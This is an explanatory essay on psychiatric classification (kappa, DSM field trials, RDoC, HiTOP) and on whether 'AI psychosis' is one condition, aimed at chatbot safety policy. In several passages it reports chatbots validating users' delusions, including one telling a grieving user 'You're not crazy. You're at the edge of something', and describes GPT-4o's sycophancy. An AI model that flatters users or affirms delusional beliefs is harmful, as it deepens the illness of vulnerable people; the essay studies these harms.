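# Building AI safety policy on contested clinical categories

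## What makes a psychiatric category reliable, valid or useful

Hundreds of millions of people use AI chatbots every week, and some of them are psychotic, manic or suicidal at the time. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Echo Chamber of One* that, with 800 million weekly users, these percentages amount to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. AI companies have added safeguards for such users, and in December 2025 the US National Association of Attorneys General wrote to the leading companies to demand more. Such rules take their key words from psychiatry, but psychiatrists dispute what some of those words mean and whether some of the newer ones, such as "AI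 psychosis", name a condition.

A safety rule needs a condition that triggers it. Suppose a company decides that its chatbot must not encourage a user's delusions. No program can apply that rule as written, so someone has to write a taxonomy, a guide to the types of sensitive conversation and the behaviour the company wants in each. Raters then read sample conversations and label the ones that fit. Engineers use the labelled examples to build and test a classifier, a program that gives each new conversation a score. If the score is above a threshold the company has picked, the chatbot changes its response, for example by offering a helpline number or no longer agreeing with the user. If nobody could say at the start what "delusion" covers, none of the later steps will settle it, even though the final score will look precise.

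Psychiatrists have long contested their own categories. Nosology, the study of how to classify diseases, has three tests for a category. It is reliable if different clinicians apply it to the same people, valid if it picks out something real, and useful if knowing that a patient fits it helps someone act. Many familiar diagnoses pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Diagnosis by symptoms

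Two manuals dominate psychiatric diagnosis. The American Psychiatric Association (APA) publishes the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), now in a revised fifth edition, DSM-5-TR. The World Health Organization publishes the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which covers all of medicine and is now in its eleventh revision.

Both define most mental disorders as syndromes, or groups of symptoms that tend to occur together. A typical DSM entry is a checklist with a minimum count. DSM-5 lists 11 symptoms of alcohol use disorder, of which two are enough for a mild case, four for a moderate one and six for a severe one. Major depression requires five symptoms out of nine. Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who led the work on the third edition, explained that four had seemed too few and six too many, as Aftab (2026) recounts in *The Future DSM*. High blood pressure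 also has a cut-off on a continuous scale, but doctors chose it to reduce heart disease. Aftab objects that the DSM's thresholds do not clearly optimise anything.

Diagnostic checklists solved the problem of clinicians using the same term differently. Before the 1970s, "schizophrenia" meant different things in different countries, and sometimes in different hospitals in the same country. When DSM-III appeared in 1980, psychiatrists held conflicting theories of what caused mental illness and had little data to choose between them. DSM-III therefore left out causes and described what a clinician could observe. Its operational definitions were concrete enough for different clinicians to apply in the same way. People who write taxonomies for chatbots are also trying to produce definitions of this kind.

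Diagnosing by symptom count has drawbacks. Two people can receive the same diagnosis with few symptoms in common, as the Association for Psychological Science notes, and a person one symptom short of the threshold receives no diagnosis.

### Reliability, and how kappa measures it

Counting how often two raters give the same answer is a badly misleading way to measure agreement on rare conditions, because the raters would agree on most cases by chance. Suppose two clinicians see the same 100 patients, and each diagnoses a disorder in 10 of them. They both diagnose it in 5 patients, each diagnoses it in 5 others, and neither diagnoses it in the remaining 85. They therefore agree on 90 of the 100 patients, but if each had assigned 10 diagnoses at random, they would still have agreed on 82 on average.

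Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. In the example, pₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 (both say yes) plus 0.9 × 0.9 (both say no), or 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement equal to chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

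The best-known use of kappa in psychiatry is the set of field trials that the APA ran before it published DSM-5. Regier and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, report the results from 11 academic centres. Researchers assigned each patient at random to two clinicians, who interviewed the patient on separate occasions without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The clinicians used their ordinary interview methods and then filled in a computer checklist of symptoms. For 23 diagnoses the trials had enough patients to estimate kappa with reasonable precision. Five came out as "very good" on the scale the researchers had chosen, nine as "good", six as "questionable" and three as "unacceptable". Some of the adult results:

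| Diagnosis | Sites | Range of kappa across sites | Pooled kappa | Researchers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 2 | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.78 | Very good |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 2 | 0.63 to 0.69 | 0.67 | Very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 2 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.56 | Good |
| Schizophrenia | 2 | 0.39 to 0.50 | 0.46 | Good |
| Major depressive disorder | 4 | 0.13 to 0.42 | 0.28 | Questionable |
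| Generalised anxiety disorder | 1 | 0.20 | n/a | Questionable |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 2 | −0.04 to 0.19 | −0.004 | Unacceptable |

Depression and generalised anxiety are two of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, so their low kappas are worrying. If two clinicians each give a diagnosis to the same share p of patients, the chance that the second confirms a diagnosis made by the first is p + κ(1 − p). At the Houston site, clinicians diagnosed PTSD in 42% of patients with a kappa of 0.69, so a second clinician would confirm about 82% of PTSD diagnoses. For depression at the same site (36% of patients, kappa 0.25), the figure is about 52%. For generalised anxiety at the University of Pennsylvania (20%, kappa 0.20), it is 36%.

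In the same formula, the chance of confirmation falls towards kappa as a condition becomes rarer and p approaches zero. This is a problem for safety rules about psychosis, which is rare among chatbot users. If two raters labelled a random sample of conversations for psychosis with a kappa of 0.3, the second would confirm only about three in ten of the first one's positive labels.

Regier and colleagues attribute depression's poor result to the design of the trials. The criteria for depression had not changed between DSM-IV and DSM-5. The DSM-IV trials had used carefully selected patients and highly trained clinicians, and many had two clinicians rate a videotape of the same interview. The DSM-5 trials took patients with little selection, and most of these patients had several problems at once. One clinician may diagnose such a patient with PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder,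 while another decides that PTSD accounts for everything, so they agree only on PTSD. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that symptoms of depression and anxiety can also fluctuate over several weeks, so the second clinician may have met the patient in a different state.

These explanations are plausible, but anyone who uses the diagnosis under ordinary conditions still faces the lower reliability, because those conditions are what lowered the score. The explanations also give reason for caution about labelled data. Two raters who read the same chat transcript, like the clinicians who watched the same videotape, will tend to agree more than two people who met the user on different days.

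The quality bands were also disputed. Before the results came out, the letter *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* objected that the organisers' proposed standard was too low. It pointed out that researchers who measured agreement on children's skin lesions had called values of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor". The DSM-5 scale calls values of 0.40 to 0.59 "good". Neither label is objectively correct, so it is best to go by the number.

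Agreement varied between sites that used the same criteria, and this variation matters as much as the averages. Kappa for borderline personality disorder was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. For disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a new childhood diagnosis, it was 0.49 at a site whose patients came mostly from an inpatient ward and close to zero at two sites that drew mainly on outpatients. Severe cases are easier to agree on, so a definition that works on a hospital ward may fail in milder populations, including the general public, who are generally less ill than outpatients.

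Schizophrenia scored a respectable 0.46. Attenuated psychotic symptoms syndrome, a proposed diagnosis for people with mild or early symptoms, also scored 0.46, but the trial found so few such patients that the confidence interval ran from 0.001 to 0.81. The reliability of this diagnosis is therefore almost unknown, even though it covers the early and partial states that a chatbot developer would presumably most like to catch.

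An attempt to define a clinical pattern can fail even when the pattern is familiar and important, as happened with mixed anxiety-depressive disorder. Primary care clinicians constantly see patients who are both anxious and depressed, and anxiety markedly reduces the effect of antidepressants. The DSM-5 work group therefore wrote a new category for the combination. The editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* reports that the category had a kappa of 0 in the trials.

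### Validity and utility

Regier and colleagues use fever as an example of reliability without validity. Clinicians can agree almost perfectly on who has a fever, yet people with fevers do not all have the same disease. Validity without reliability is harder to imagine. If a diagnosis depends on who did the interview, the patients who receive it are unlikely to share a cause or respond to the same treatment.

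In 1970, Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed the classic method for showing that a diagnosis is valid. It uses five kinds of evidence: a clear clinical description, laboratory studies, criteria that exclude other disorders, follow-up studies of whether patients keep the same diagnosis, and studies of whether the disorder runs in families. They used this method to argue that schizophrenia with a good prognosis is a different illness, not a mild form of schizophrenia.

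In *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Kendell and Jablensky (2003) argue that Robins and Guze assumed that psychiatric diseases are separate from one another, which they needed to prove. The five criteria help to decide whether a condition is one disease or another, but they do not test that assumption. A disorder that shades gradually into its neighbours could still run in families and predict outcomes to some degree. Kendell and Jablensky therefore ask for a "zone of rarity" around a syndrome. If every patient were plotted by symptoms, a valid syndrome would appear as a cluster, with few intermediate cases between it and the next cluster or between it and normal life. A disorder defined by an underlying feature rather than symptoms, such as the extra chromosome in Down's syndrome, also counts as valid if that feature clearly sets it apart.

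By this standard, most psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia, have not been shown to be valid. Most attempts to find natural boundaries had failed by 2003, though Kendell and Jablensky add that few researchers had run the right kind of study. They also mention two warning signs that are much easier to check than a zone of rarity. The first is that a small change in the definition greatly changes how many people meet it, as happens with depression. The second, which anyone can already check for "AI psychosis", is that several rival definitions pick out overlapping but different groups.

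They also worry about reification, which means treating a label as a real thing. Once a diagnosis has a name and an official list of criteria, people start using it to explain the symptoms it only summarises.

A diagnosis can be useful even if it isn't valid. Kendell and Jablensky say that a category has utility if it provides nontrivial information about prognosis or likely response to treatment, or generates testable claims about causes and correlates. A diagnosis of schizophrenia does this whether or not schizophrenia has natural boundaries. They treat validity as all or nothing and the same in every context, whereas utility comes in degrees and depends on the user. They suggest that schizophrenia may be an invaluable concept for a psychiatrist but of little use to a criminal lawyer.

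Ghaemi and Ruffalo (2026), in *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes*, argue that a reliable but false diagnostic dictionary is worse than none. They count 14 validated diagnoses in the research criteria that preceded DSM-III and 292 in DSM-III itself, and conclude that the other 278 were invalid. The count shows at most that those diagnoses were untested, and an untested diagnosis may turn out to be valid. Their historical point is stronger. DSM-III's editors hoped that reliable definitions would let later researchers discover which diagnoses were real and revise the rest, but more than forty years later this has mostly not happened.

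Utility seems to be the right test of a category for a safety rule, provided it means usefulness for that rule. In a clinic, a diagnosis is useful if it helps a doctor choose a drug or predict a relapse. A chatbot developer has to decide what the model should write next, and a category that is excellent for the clinic may be useless for that decision. Conversely, a description that is not a diagnosis in any manual, such as "user who has not slept for three days and believes the chatbot is giving instructions", might be a good trigger for a safety rule.

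### RDoC, HiTOP and the next DSM

Thomas Insel criticized the DSM in *Transforming Diagnosis* (2013), a post published weeks before DSM-5. Insel was then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), which funds research on mental illness. He said the manual was reliable but lacked validity, because its diagnoses were based on a consensus about clusters of symptoms and not on any laboratory measure. He wrote that in the rest of medicine, this would be like classifying diseases by the nature of chest pain or the quality of a fever. He also said that NIMH would be moving its research away from DSM categories.

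Its alternative was the Research Domain Criteria, or RDoC, which NIMH had been developing since 2009. RDoC starts from normal mental functions and asks how they go wrong. NIMH's *Revolutionizing the Study of Mental Disorders* describes the framework's broad domains. There were originally five:

- negative valence (responses to fear, threat and loss)
- positive valence (working for and enjoying rewards)
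- cognitive processes, such as attention and memory
- social processes
- arousal and regulation, including sleep

NIMH added a sixth domain, sensorimotor processes, in 2018. Each domain contains narrower "constructs", which researchers can measure through several "units of analysis", from genes and brain circuits to behaviour and patients' self-reports. Every construct is a dimension that runs from normal to abnormal, with no cutoff set in advance.

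*Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC* (Morris, Sanislow and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which 28% of patients with schizophrenia did not differ significantly from healthy people on cognitive measures, while 46% of patients with psychotic bipolar disorder were moderately or severely impaired. Psychiatrists tend to think of schizophrenia as a disorder of severe cognitive impairment and of bipolar disorder as a disorder of mood, but inferring cognitive impairment from the diagnosis would have been wrong for many of these patients.

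The standard reply is that clinicians cannot use RDoC to record a diagnosis. The journalist John Horgan made this point in the headline of a Scientific American article, which said that Insel had rejected psychiatry's "bible" and replaced it with nothing. Insel had acknowledged, in a passage that Mad in America quotes, that NIMH did not yet have the data to design a diagnostic system around biological markers or cognitive performance. Two weeks after the post, he and the APA's president-elect, Jeffrey Lieberman, issued a joint statement about their organisations' shared interests. Morris and colleagues, who include the project's leaders, now say that existing diagnostic criteria remain the standard for clinical use and that RDoC research carries on alongside them. Since RDoC was never a diagnostic manual, it has not failed as one, but a company also cannot take a trigger from it.

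In a third approach, the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), researchers build dimensions from statistics on which symptoms tend to rise and fall together in large groups of people. Narrow dimensions sit inside broad ones. "Distress" and "fear", for example, are separate parts of a wider "internalizing" spectrum. A patient gets a profile of scores rather than one or more DSM diagnoses. Aftab thinks HiTOP's broad spectra are more stable than DSM diagnoses and wants the next DSM to include the system in an appendix.

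Dimensions describe people more accurately than categories do, but making decisions with them still requires a cut-off. A chatbot either shows the helpline message or doesn't, so somebody has to choose the score at which it appears. HiTOP avoids arbitrary category boundaries, but this threshold is arbitrary too. The committee now planning the next DSM defends categories on similar grounds, arguing that clinical decisions are choices among a limited set of options.

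That committee published its plans in January 2026. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026), an assessment would have four parts: the patient's circumstances, biological factors, diagnoses at different levels of detail, and symptoms such as anxiety that cut across many diagnoses. The manual would be renamed the Diagnostic and Scientific Manual and published online, where the APA could update it continuously, though WBHM (2026) reported that the association had set no strict timeline. As of June, the committee was still working on both the framework and the individual disorders.

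Under the plan, a clinician with little information could stop at a broad label such as "psychosis" and leave the specific diagnosis open, which more accurately reflects what anyone can learn from a chat log. The plan also addresses biological markers. Bruce Cuthbert, who led the development of RDoC, now co-leads the DSM's subcommittee on them, so the two projects are no longer simply rivals. But the subcommittee reports that, apart from recent progress on Alzheimer's disease, no marker is yet specific and sensitive enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis. RDoC remains a framework for research (Sanislow, 2025).

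For now, rule-writers have to work with DSM-5-TR and ICD-11, which both have gaps. One serious gap is that the DSM has no separate entry for postpartum psychosis, which *Should Postpartum Psychosis Be Included in the DSM?* (Mirhom, 2026) argues it deserves. Clinicians have to record it as a mood disorder or a brief psychotic disorder, with a note that it began during pregnancy or within four weeks of delivery. A condition's absence from the manual is therefore weak evidence that it does not exist.

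### Psychosis, delusion and mania

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality. Its usual signs are delusions, hallucinations (perceptions with no external source), and disorganised speech or behaviour. People with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, severe depression or dementia can all become psychotic, so psychosis is not a single illness.

That is probably one reason why the manuals leave the word "psychosis" so loose. They exist to define disorders, and psychosis is a feature of many. Nielsen and Osler (2026) observe in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that DSM-5 and ICD-11 usually leave it undefined, and that ICD-11 instead lists features such as hallucinations. DSM-III defined the adjective "psychotic" as a gross impairment in "reality testing", and ICD-11 still uses that phrase in its account of schizophrenia. Reality testing, an old psychoanalytic idea, is the ability to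 tell one's own wishes and fantasies from the outside world. Nielsen and Osler object that it makes psychosis sound either present or absent, when in practice a clinician has to judge a person against a social and cultural background. They prefer to describe psychosis as a change in a person's entire sense of what is real and shared with others. That may well be closer to the experience, but it is much harder to turn into a checklist, and the same conflict between accurate and usable descriptions recurs throughout the subject.

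DSM-5 defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence." The ICD-11 definition is similar but adds that the beliefs are not culturally normative. Neither requires the belief to be false, which is sensible, because a man who is certain, for no good reason, that his wife is unfaithful may be deluded even if she is having an affair.

Many ordinary people hold fixed beliefs despite the evidence against them. Nielsen and Osler list overvalued ideas, religious experiences, conspiracy theories and superstition among the things that the DSM-5 definition fails to separate from delusion. The definition also misses some delusions, since a belief can lack each of the textbook marks (certainty, resistance to argument, impossible content) and still be one. The cultural clause in ICD-11 is meant to protect religious belief in particular. In practice, it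 requires the clinician to judge whether a belief is strange for the person's community, rather than strange in general, and so to decide which community counts. A small church surely counts, but it is less clear whether an internet forum does.

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot that God has given her a task. This is an ordinary thing to say in many congregations, but it may be a symptom if she quit her job on Monday and has barely slept since. A psychiatrist would ask about her sleep and work, find out what other members of her church make of the statement, and perhaps call her sister. A classifier has only the transcript, which may contain none of this information.

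The lack of sleep suggests mania, the third term that safety rules often use. A manic episode is a period of abnormally high, expansive or irritable mood and markedly increased energy or activity. Under the DSM, it must last at least a week, or any length of time if the person needs hospital care. It must also include several other symptoms, such as inflated self-esteem, little need for sleep, rapid speech, racing thoughts, distractibility and reckless spending or sex, and it must cause serious impairment, require hospital care or include psychotic symptoms. Mania is the defining feature of bipolar I disorder. It is easier to identify than delusion because several of its signs are changes in behaviour that other people can see. But identifying it requires comparing a person's mood and behaviour over several days with what is usual for them, which a single conversation rarely allows. Severe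 mania can also include delusions, often grandiose ones. The two can be hard to tell apart from a few messages, and OpenAI's 0.07% figure covers psychosis and mania together.

### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Kappa measures agreement between two raters, neither of whom is assumed to be correct. Engineers usually judge a classifier with three other measures, which compare its output with a reference label that they treat as the truth.

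Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real. Sensitivity and specificity describe the classifier's performance among cases and non-cases respectively, while positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is.

If 10 of 10,000 users are psychotic, a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% will flag 9 of them, along with 1% of the other 9,990, which is about 100 people. Of the roughly 109 flagged users, 9 are psychotic, so the positive predictive value is about 8%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the 100 or so people flagged wrongly, since a gentle suggestion to take a break does them little harm but a call to the police could harm them seriously.

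All three measures depend on knowing who the real cases are. In psychiatry, clinicians make that judgment, and they disagree. In the earlier example, two clinicians each diagnosed 10 patients out of 100 and agreed on 5, for a kappa of 0.44. A classifier that copied the first clinician perfectly would have a sensitivity and a positive predictive value of only 50% when tested against the second.

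## Whether "AI psychosis" is one condition

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard published an article asking whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. Two years later journalists were describing people who seemed to have developed such delusions, and "AI psychosis" became the popular name for the phenomenon. It is not a diagnosis in the DSM or the ICD, so neither defines who counts as a case. Researchers have written their own definitions, which do not cover the same people.

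### Competing definitions

The broadest definition comes from Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*: the onset or worsening of "adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged interaction with generative AI. It does not require psychosis. Nielsen and Osler object that it includes the worry and insomnia of generalised anxiety disorder, although a patient with these symptoms often knows that something is wrong and has not lost touch with reality. Au Yeung and colleagues thought that "LLM-induced psychological destabilisation", which refers to the large language models behind chatbots, might be more precise, but they kept the popular name for simplicity. They fed scripted conversations to eight models and scored the replies. A loose definition of the human condition matters little in a test like that, but it would make a count of patients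 unreliable.

In their 2026 paper, Au Yeung and colleagues narrowed the definition to psychotic symptoms. They also changed the name to "AI-associated psychosis", which leaves open whether the chatbot caused the symptoms.

The psychiatrist Adrian Preda preferred "AI-induced psychosis" in a 2025 special report. Nielsen and Osler quote the definition, which describes a "complex clinical syndrome": psychotic symptoms together with altered mood and behaviour, little insight, bad judgment, and disturbances of sleep, appetite or energy. The definition requires psychosis, but the other features would fit many severe episodes of bipolar disorder or psychotic depression, and the quoted sentence does not mention chatbots. The syndrome is set apart only by being called "induced", which is a claim about its cause.

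In 2026, Hamilton Morrin and colleagues proposed the narrower term "AI-associated delusions". Most of the reported patients have delusions, and few have the hallucinations or disorganised speech that are common in schizophrenia. Morrin's group had earlier collected 17 possible cases from the news, none clinically validated. Three themes recurred: a spiritual awakening or mission, a belief that the AI was conscious or godlike, and a conviction that the chatbot returned the user's love.

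Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous took another approach in 2026 and sorted cases by what the chatbot contributes. Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, had expected a wave of patients after reading the news. According to the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the wave never came. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* summarises the four roles in the typology:

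- A catalyst sets off new symptoms after intense use.
- An amplifier strengthens early symptoms by weakening the person's reality testing.
- A co-author develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges.
- An object is what the delusion is about, as when someone believes that an AI is a god.

Catalyst cases can be hard to distinguish from amplifier cases. Schizophrenia and related disorders often begin with a prodrome, a period of faint symptoms that may go unnoticed for months. A patient whose symptoms seem to start with chatbot use may have had milder ones before, so some apparent catalyst cases are probably amplifier cases with an incomplete history.

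Four invented cases show how far the definitions diverge:

| Case | Any adverse psychiatric symptom | AI-induced psychosis | AI-associated delusions | Chatbot's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety and insomnia get worse during weeks of heavy use | Yes | No | No | None of the four |
| A first manic episode with grandiose delusions, which a chatbot praised | Yes | Only if the chatbot induced it | Yes | Catalyst or amplifier |
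| Voices that a patient has heard for years get worse during heavy use, without delusions | Yes | Doubtful | No | Amplifier |
| Someone who has never used a chatbot believes that one runs the government | No | No | No | Object |

### Case reports, patient records and opinion

Early research on AI psychosis offered more theory than patient data. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on the topic, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users.

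*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman treated at the University of California, San Francisco. She had no history of psychosis or mania, and she had worked on language models. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she hoped that a chatbot could bring him back in digital form. The chatbot told her, "You're not crazy. You're at the edge of something," in an exchange quoted by López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

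This appears to be new psychosis in a person with no psychotic history, but she was also taking a prescribed stimulant and an antidepressant, and she had a 36-hour sleep deficit. Any of these can contribute to mania or psychosis in some people. Dolan (2025), in *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion*, notes that sleep loss or medication might have been the real cause. Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine madness*, report a patient whose AI psychosis occurred together with a substance-induced one, which makes that case similarly hard to interpret. A case report can establish that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, but it can't separate the effects of causes that occurred at the same time.

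Patient records offer more cases but less detail. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of a large Danish psychiatric service and found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them. The most common harms included delusions, suicidality and self-harm, and some patients' eating disorders seemed to have got worse. As PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports, the researchers acknowledged that these patients might have deteriorated anyway. Doctors in the service did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search found only patients who happened to mention them. Østergaard therefore calls the 38 the tip of the iceberg. That may be right, but this kind of search can't show how many cases it missed.

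*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 reports submitted to researchers by people who believed a chatbot had harmed them or someone they knew. Raters judged that delusions were present in 102 reports, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Grandiose beliefs (58 of the 102) were more common than persecutory ones (35). The raters did not code delusions in the other 83 reports (45%), so a safety team that looked only for delusions would have missed them. Nobody verified the reports, and they cannot show how common these harms are among users.

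The Society of Digital Psychiatry surveyed its members about "AI psychosis" in January and February 2026 and received 97 responses. *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, published by JMIR Publications, reports that 94 members answered a question about how they viewed the phenomenon. Of these, 58 (62%) chose "misleading, but concerning", 19 chose "concerning, full-stop", 8 chose "overblown" and 9 wrote in something else.

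The published summary concludes that most members reject AI psychosis as a separate diagnosis, but none of the listed questions was about that. A psychiatrist might find the term misleading because it implies a cause, or because "psychosis" is too strong for some of the cases, and still think there is a new condition to name. The summary also reports that a third of respondents had encountered someone using AI for mental health purposes, but the question was whether they had treated patients whose beliefs or symptoms AI had influenced. The survey is decent evidence that clinicians interested in digital psychiatry dislike the label and worry about the harm, but it doesn't show much else.

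### Counting cases at Vanderbilt

The best clinical data so far come from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Clinicians there had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI, and Zachary Bergson and colleagues went through the hospital's records to count them. They published the results in JAMA Psychiatry in October 2026.

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the method. The team searched electronic records from December 2022 onwards for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then excluded records unrelated to AI and patients whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. Three raters read the clinical notes of the remaining 73 patients and judged that 28 had AI psychosis and 17 had used chatbots with neutral effect. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no documented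 chatbot use. The raters then assigned the AI psychosis cases to the four roles.

Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that 215,712 patients received mental health care at the centre during the study period. The chatbot was an amplifier in 64% of the AI psychosis cases and an object in 21%. Lee's *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* ("What is 'AI psychosis'?") (2026) reports that the chatbot was an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in 6, a catalyst in 3 and a co-author in none, and that one case fitted none of the roles.

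These figures allow a direct test of how much the definition matters:

| Who counts as a case | Patients | Per 100,000 mental health patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst cases only | 3 | 1.4 |
| Catalyst and amplifier cases | 21 | 9.7 |
| Everyone the raters classed as having AI psychosis | 28 | 13.0 |
| The same 28, plus AI-themed delusions without documented chatbot use | 56 | 26.0 |

The highest count is nearly 19 times the lowest, although the hospital, the search and the raters are the same throughout. Which row to use depends on the question. The 3 is the relevant count for whether chatbots bring on psychosis in people without symptoms. The 56 shows how often AI turns up as a theme in delusions, but it is weak evidence of what chatbots do to people. Psychiatric News calls the condition "AI-induced psychosis" when reporting the 28, though in most of them the chatbot worsened symptoms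 the patient already had.

The AI was the focus of the delusion in all 6 object cases, as it was for the 28 patients in the comparison group. Going by the category descriptions, the two groups differ only in that someone recorded that the 6 had used a chatbot. One more question at an intake interview could therefore move a patient from one group to the other.

These rates also do not measure the risk of using a chatbot, because the denominator is everyone who received mental health care, whether or not they had ever used ChatGPT. The records cannot provide a better denominator, since clinicians have little reason to note ordinary use, such as a patient writing a cover letter with ChatGPT. For the same reason, although the raters classed 28 of the 45 patients with psychosis and documented chatbot use (62%) as having AI psychosis, this does not show that chatbots make most psychotic users worse.

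Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users and 8 of the 28 patients with AI-themed delusions. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, which would make a chatbot that always has an answer especially risky. This is plausible, but another possible explanation, which Lee mentions, is that clinicians interview first-episode patients at greater length and so are more likely to record their chatbot use.

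The researchers also point out that 24 of the 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. That model became known for sycophancy, or agreeing with users and flattering them at the expense of accuracy. But about 57% of the study period fell after the release, so at a steady rate about 16 of the 28 cases would have come after it. The eight extra cases could be due to GPT-4o, to growth in chatbot use, or to doctors who had read about AI psychosis and begun to ask about it. The later period also includes GPT-4o's successors.

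The study covers a single hospital and, more seriously, uses a rating system that nobody had clinically validated. To call a chatbot an amplifier, a rater has to judge that the patient's symptoms would have been milder without it. Clinical notes rarely contain evidence that could settle this, so three careful raters could agree and still be wrong. According to Lee, Sheffield accepts that the study cannot show whether AI use causes psychosis or makes it worse.

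### The case for recognising it

Au Yeung and colleagues give arguments for and against recognising AI-associated psychosis as a distinct clinical entity. One argument in favour is that clinicians more readily recognise conditions that have a name. For example, DSM-5 listed internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study, ICD-11 added gaming disorder in 2018, and awareness of problem gaming rose.

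The Danish and Vanderbilt studies both depended on what doctors happened to write down, so cases are surely being missed. Finding them does not require a new diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues also propose a "technological history", a set of questions about which chatbots a patient uses, for how long and at what hours, whether the patient has given the AI a name or acted on its advice, and what happens when they stop using it. Doctors could start asking these questions now, just as they already ask about drinking without first deciding that the patient has an alcohol use disorder.

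The argument from research is better. If one team counts cases in which AI acted as a catalyst and another counts everyone with an AI-themed delusion, their results cannot be combined, and the Vanderbilt figures show how large the discrepancy could be. Au Yeung and colleagues want psychiatrists, AI researchers and people who have been through such episodes to agree on a working definition, perhaps by a Delphi process, in which a panel votes in several rounds and sees the group's answers after each one. The need for comparable results is a good reason to have a research definition, but not yet to put one in a diagnostic manual, given how few of DSM-III's provisional categories later researchers managed to confirm or discard.

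Recognition might also help regulators track harm, but they don't need it to collect reports. Doctors and patients in the UK report suspected side effects through the medicines regulator's Yellow Card scheme, which Au Yeung and colleagues sensibly suggest extending to mental health harms from AI. Side-effect reporting works without a separate disease for each drug. A doctor whose patient hallucinates on a new medicine reports the hallucinations and the medicine's name. A report of "grandiose delusions, four months of nightly ChatGPT use" would be just as informative, and would remain useful if psychiatrists later dropped the term "AI psychosis".

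Au Yeung and colleagues place most weight on accountability, arguing that a recognised harm is harder for companies and governments to ignore. Even Nielsen and Osler, who are sceptical of the category, concede that a provocative term may be one of the few tools available while regulation is weak. OpenAI added safeguards and US attorneys general made their demands without waiting for a diagnosis, so the popular label seems to have been enough. But its influence can fade quickly. Nielsen and Osler recount that OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable after a public outcry, then made it friendlier again within weeks because users complained it was cold.

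All these arguments concern the benefits of having a name, but Au Yeung and colleagues offer one about the illness itself. They compare the reported cases with the symptoms in DSM-5-TR and ICD-11 and argue that the cases look different from established psychotic disorders. Delusions dominate and hallucinations are rare. People withdraw from friends and family but are intensely sociable with the chatbot. Patients with classical delusions of control feel that an outside force has intruded on their minds, whereas some of these users willingly hand their decisions over to the AI.

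The comparison is suggestive, but Au Yeung and colleagues stress that it is based on media stories and case reports and is not a set of diagnostic criteria. It may partly reflect which cases get into the news, since a person with a grand theory and thousands of pages of chat logs makes a more appealing news story than one who is too disorganised to give an interview. Delusions without other prominent psychotic symptoms also already have a diagnosis, delusional disorder.

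On their account, the new element may be that the chatbot actively helps construct the delusion. The Vanderbilt raters found no such co-authorship in 28 cases, which weakens the case for a new category but does not refute the idea. Zero out of 28 is compatible with a true share of up to about 10%. Co-authorship would also show up in the conversations, which doctors' notes seldom include, so the chat logs that the UCSF psychiatrists hope to study are the right place to look.

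### The case against

Nielsen and Osler mainly object that the category lumps together conditions that psychiatrists have good reason to keep apart. They use the psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers's distinction between the form of an experience (whether it is a memory, a perception or a hallucination, for example) and its content (what it is about). Content is a poor guide to diagnosis. A belief that the neighbours are spying can occur in delusional disorder, schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease, which need different treatments. A belief that ChatGPT is conscious could be just as unhelpful for diagnosis.

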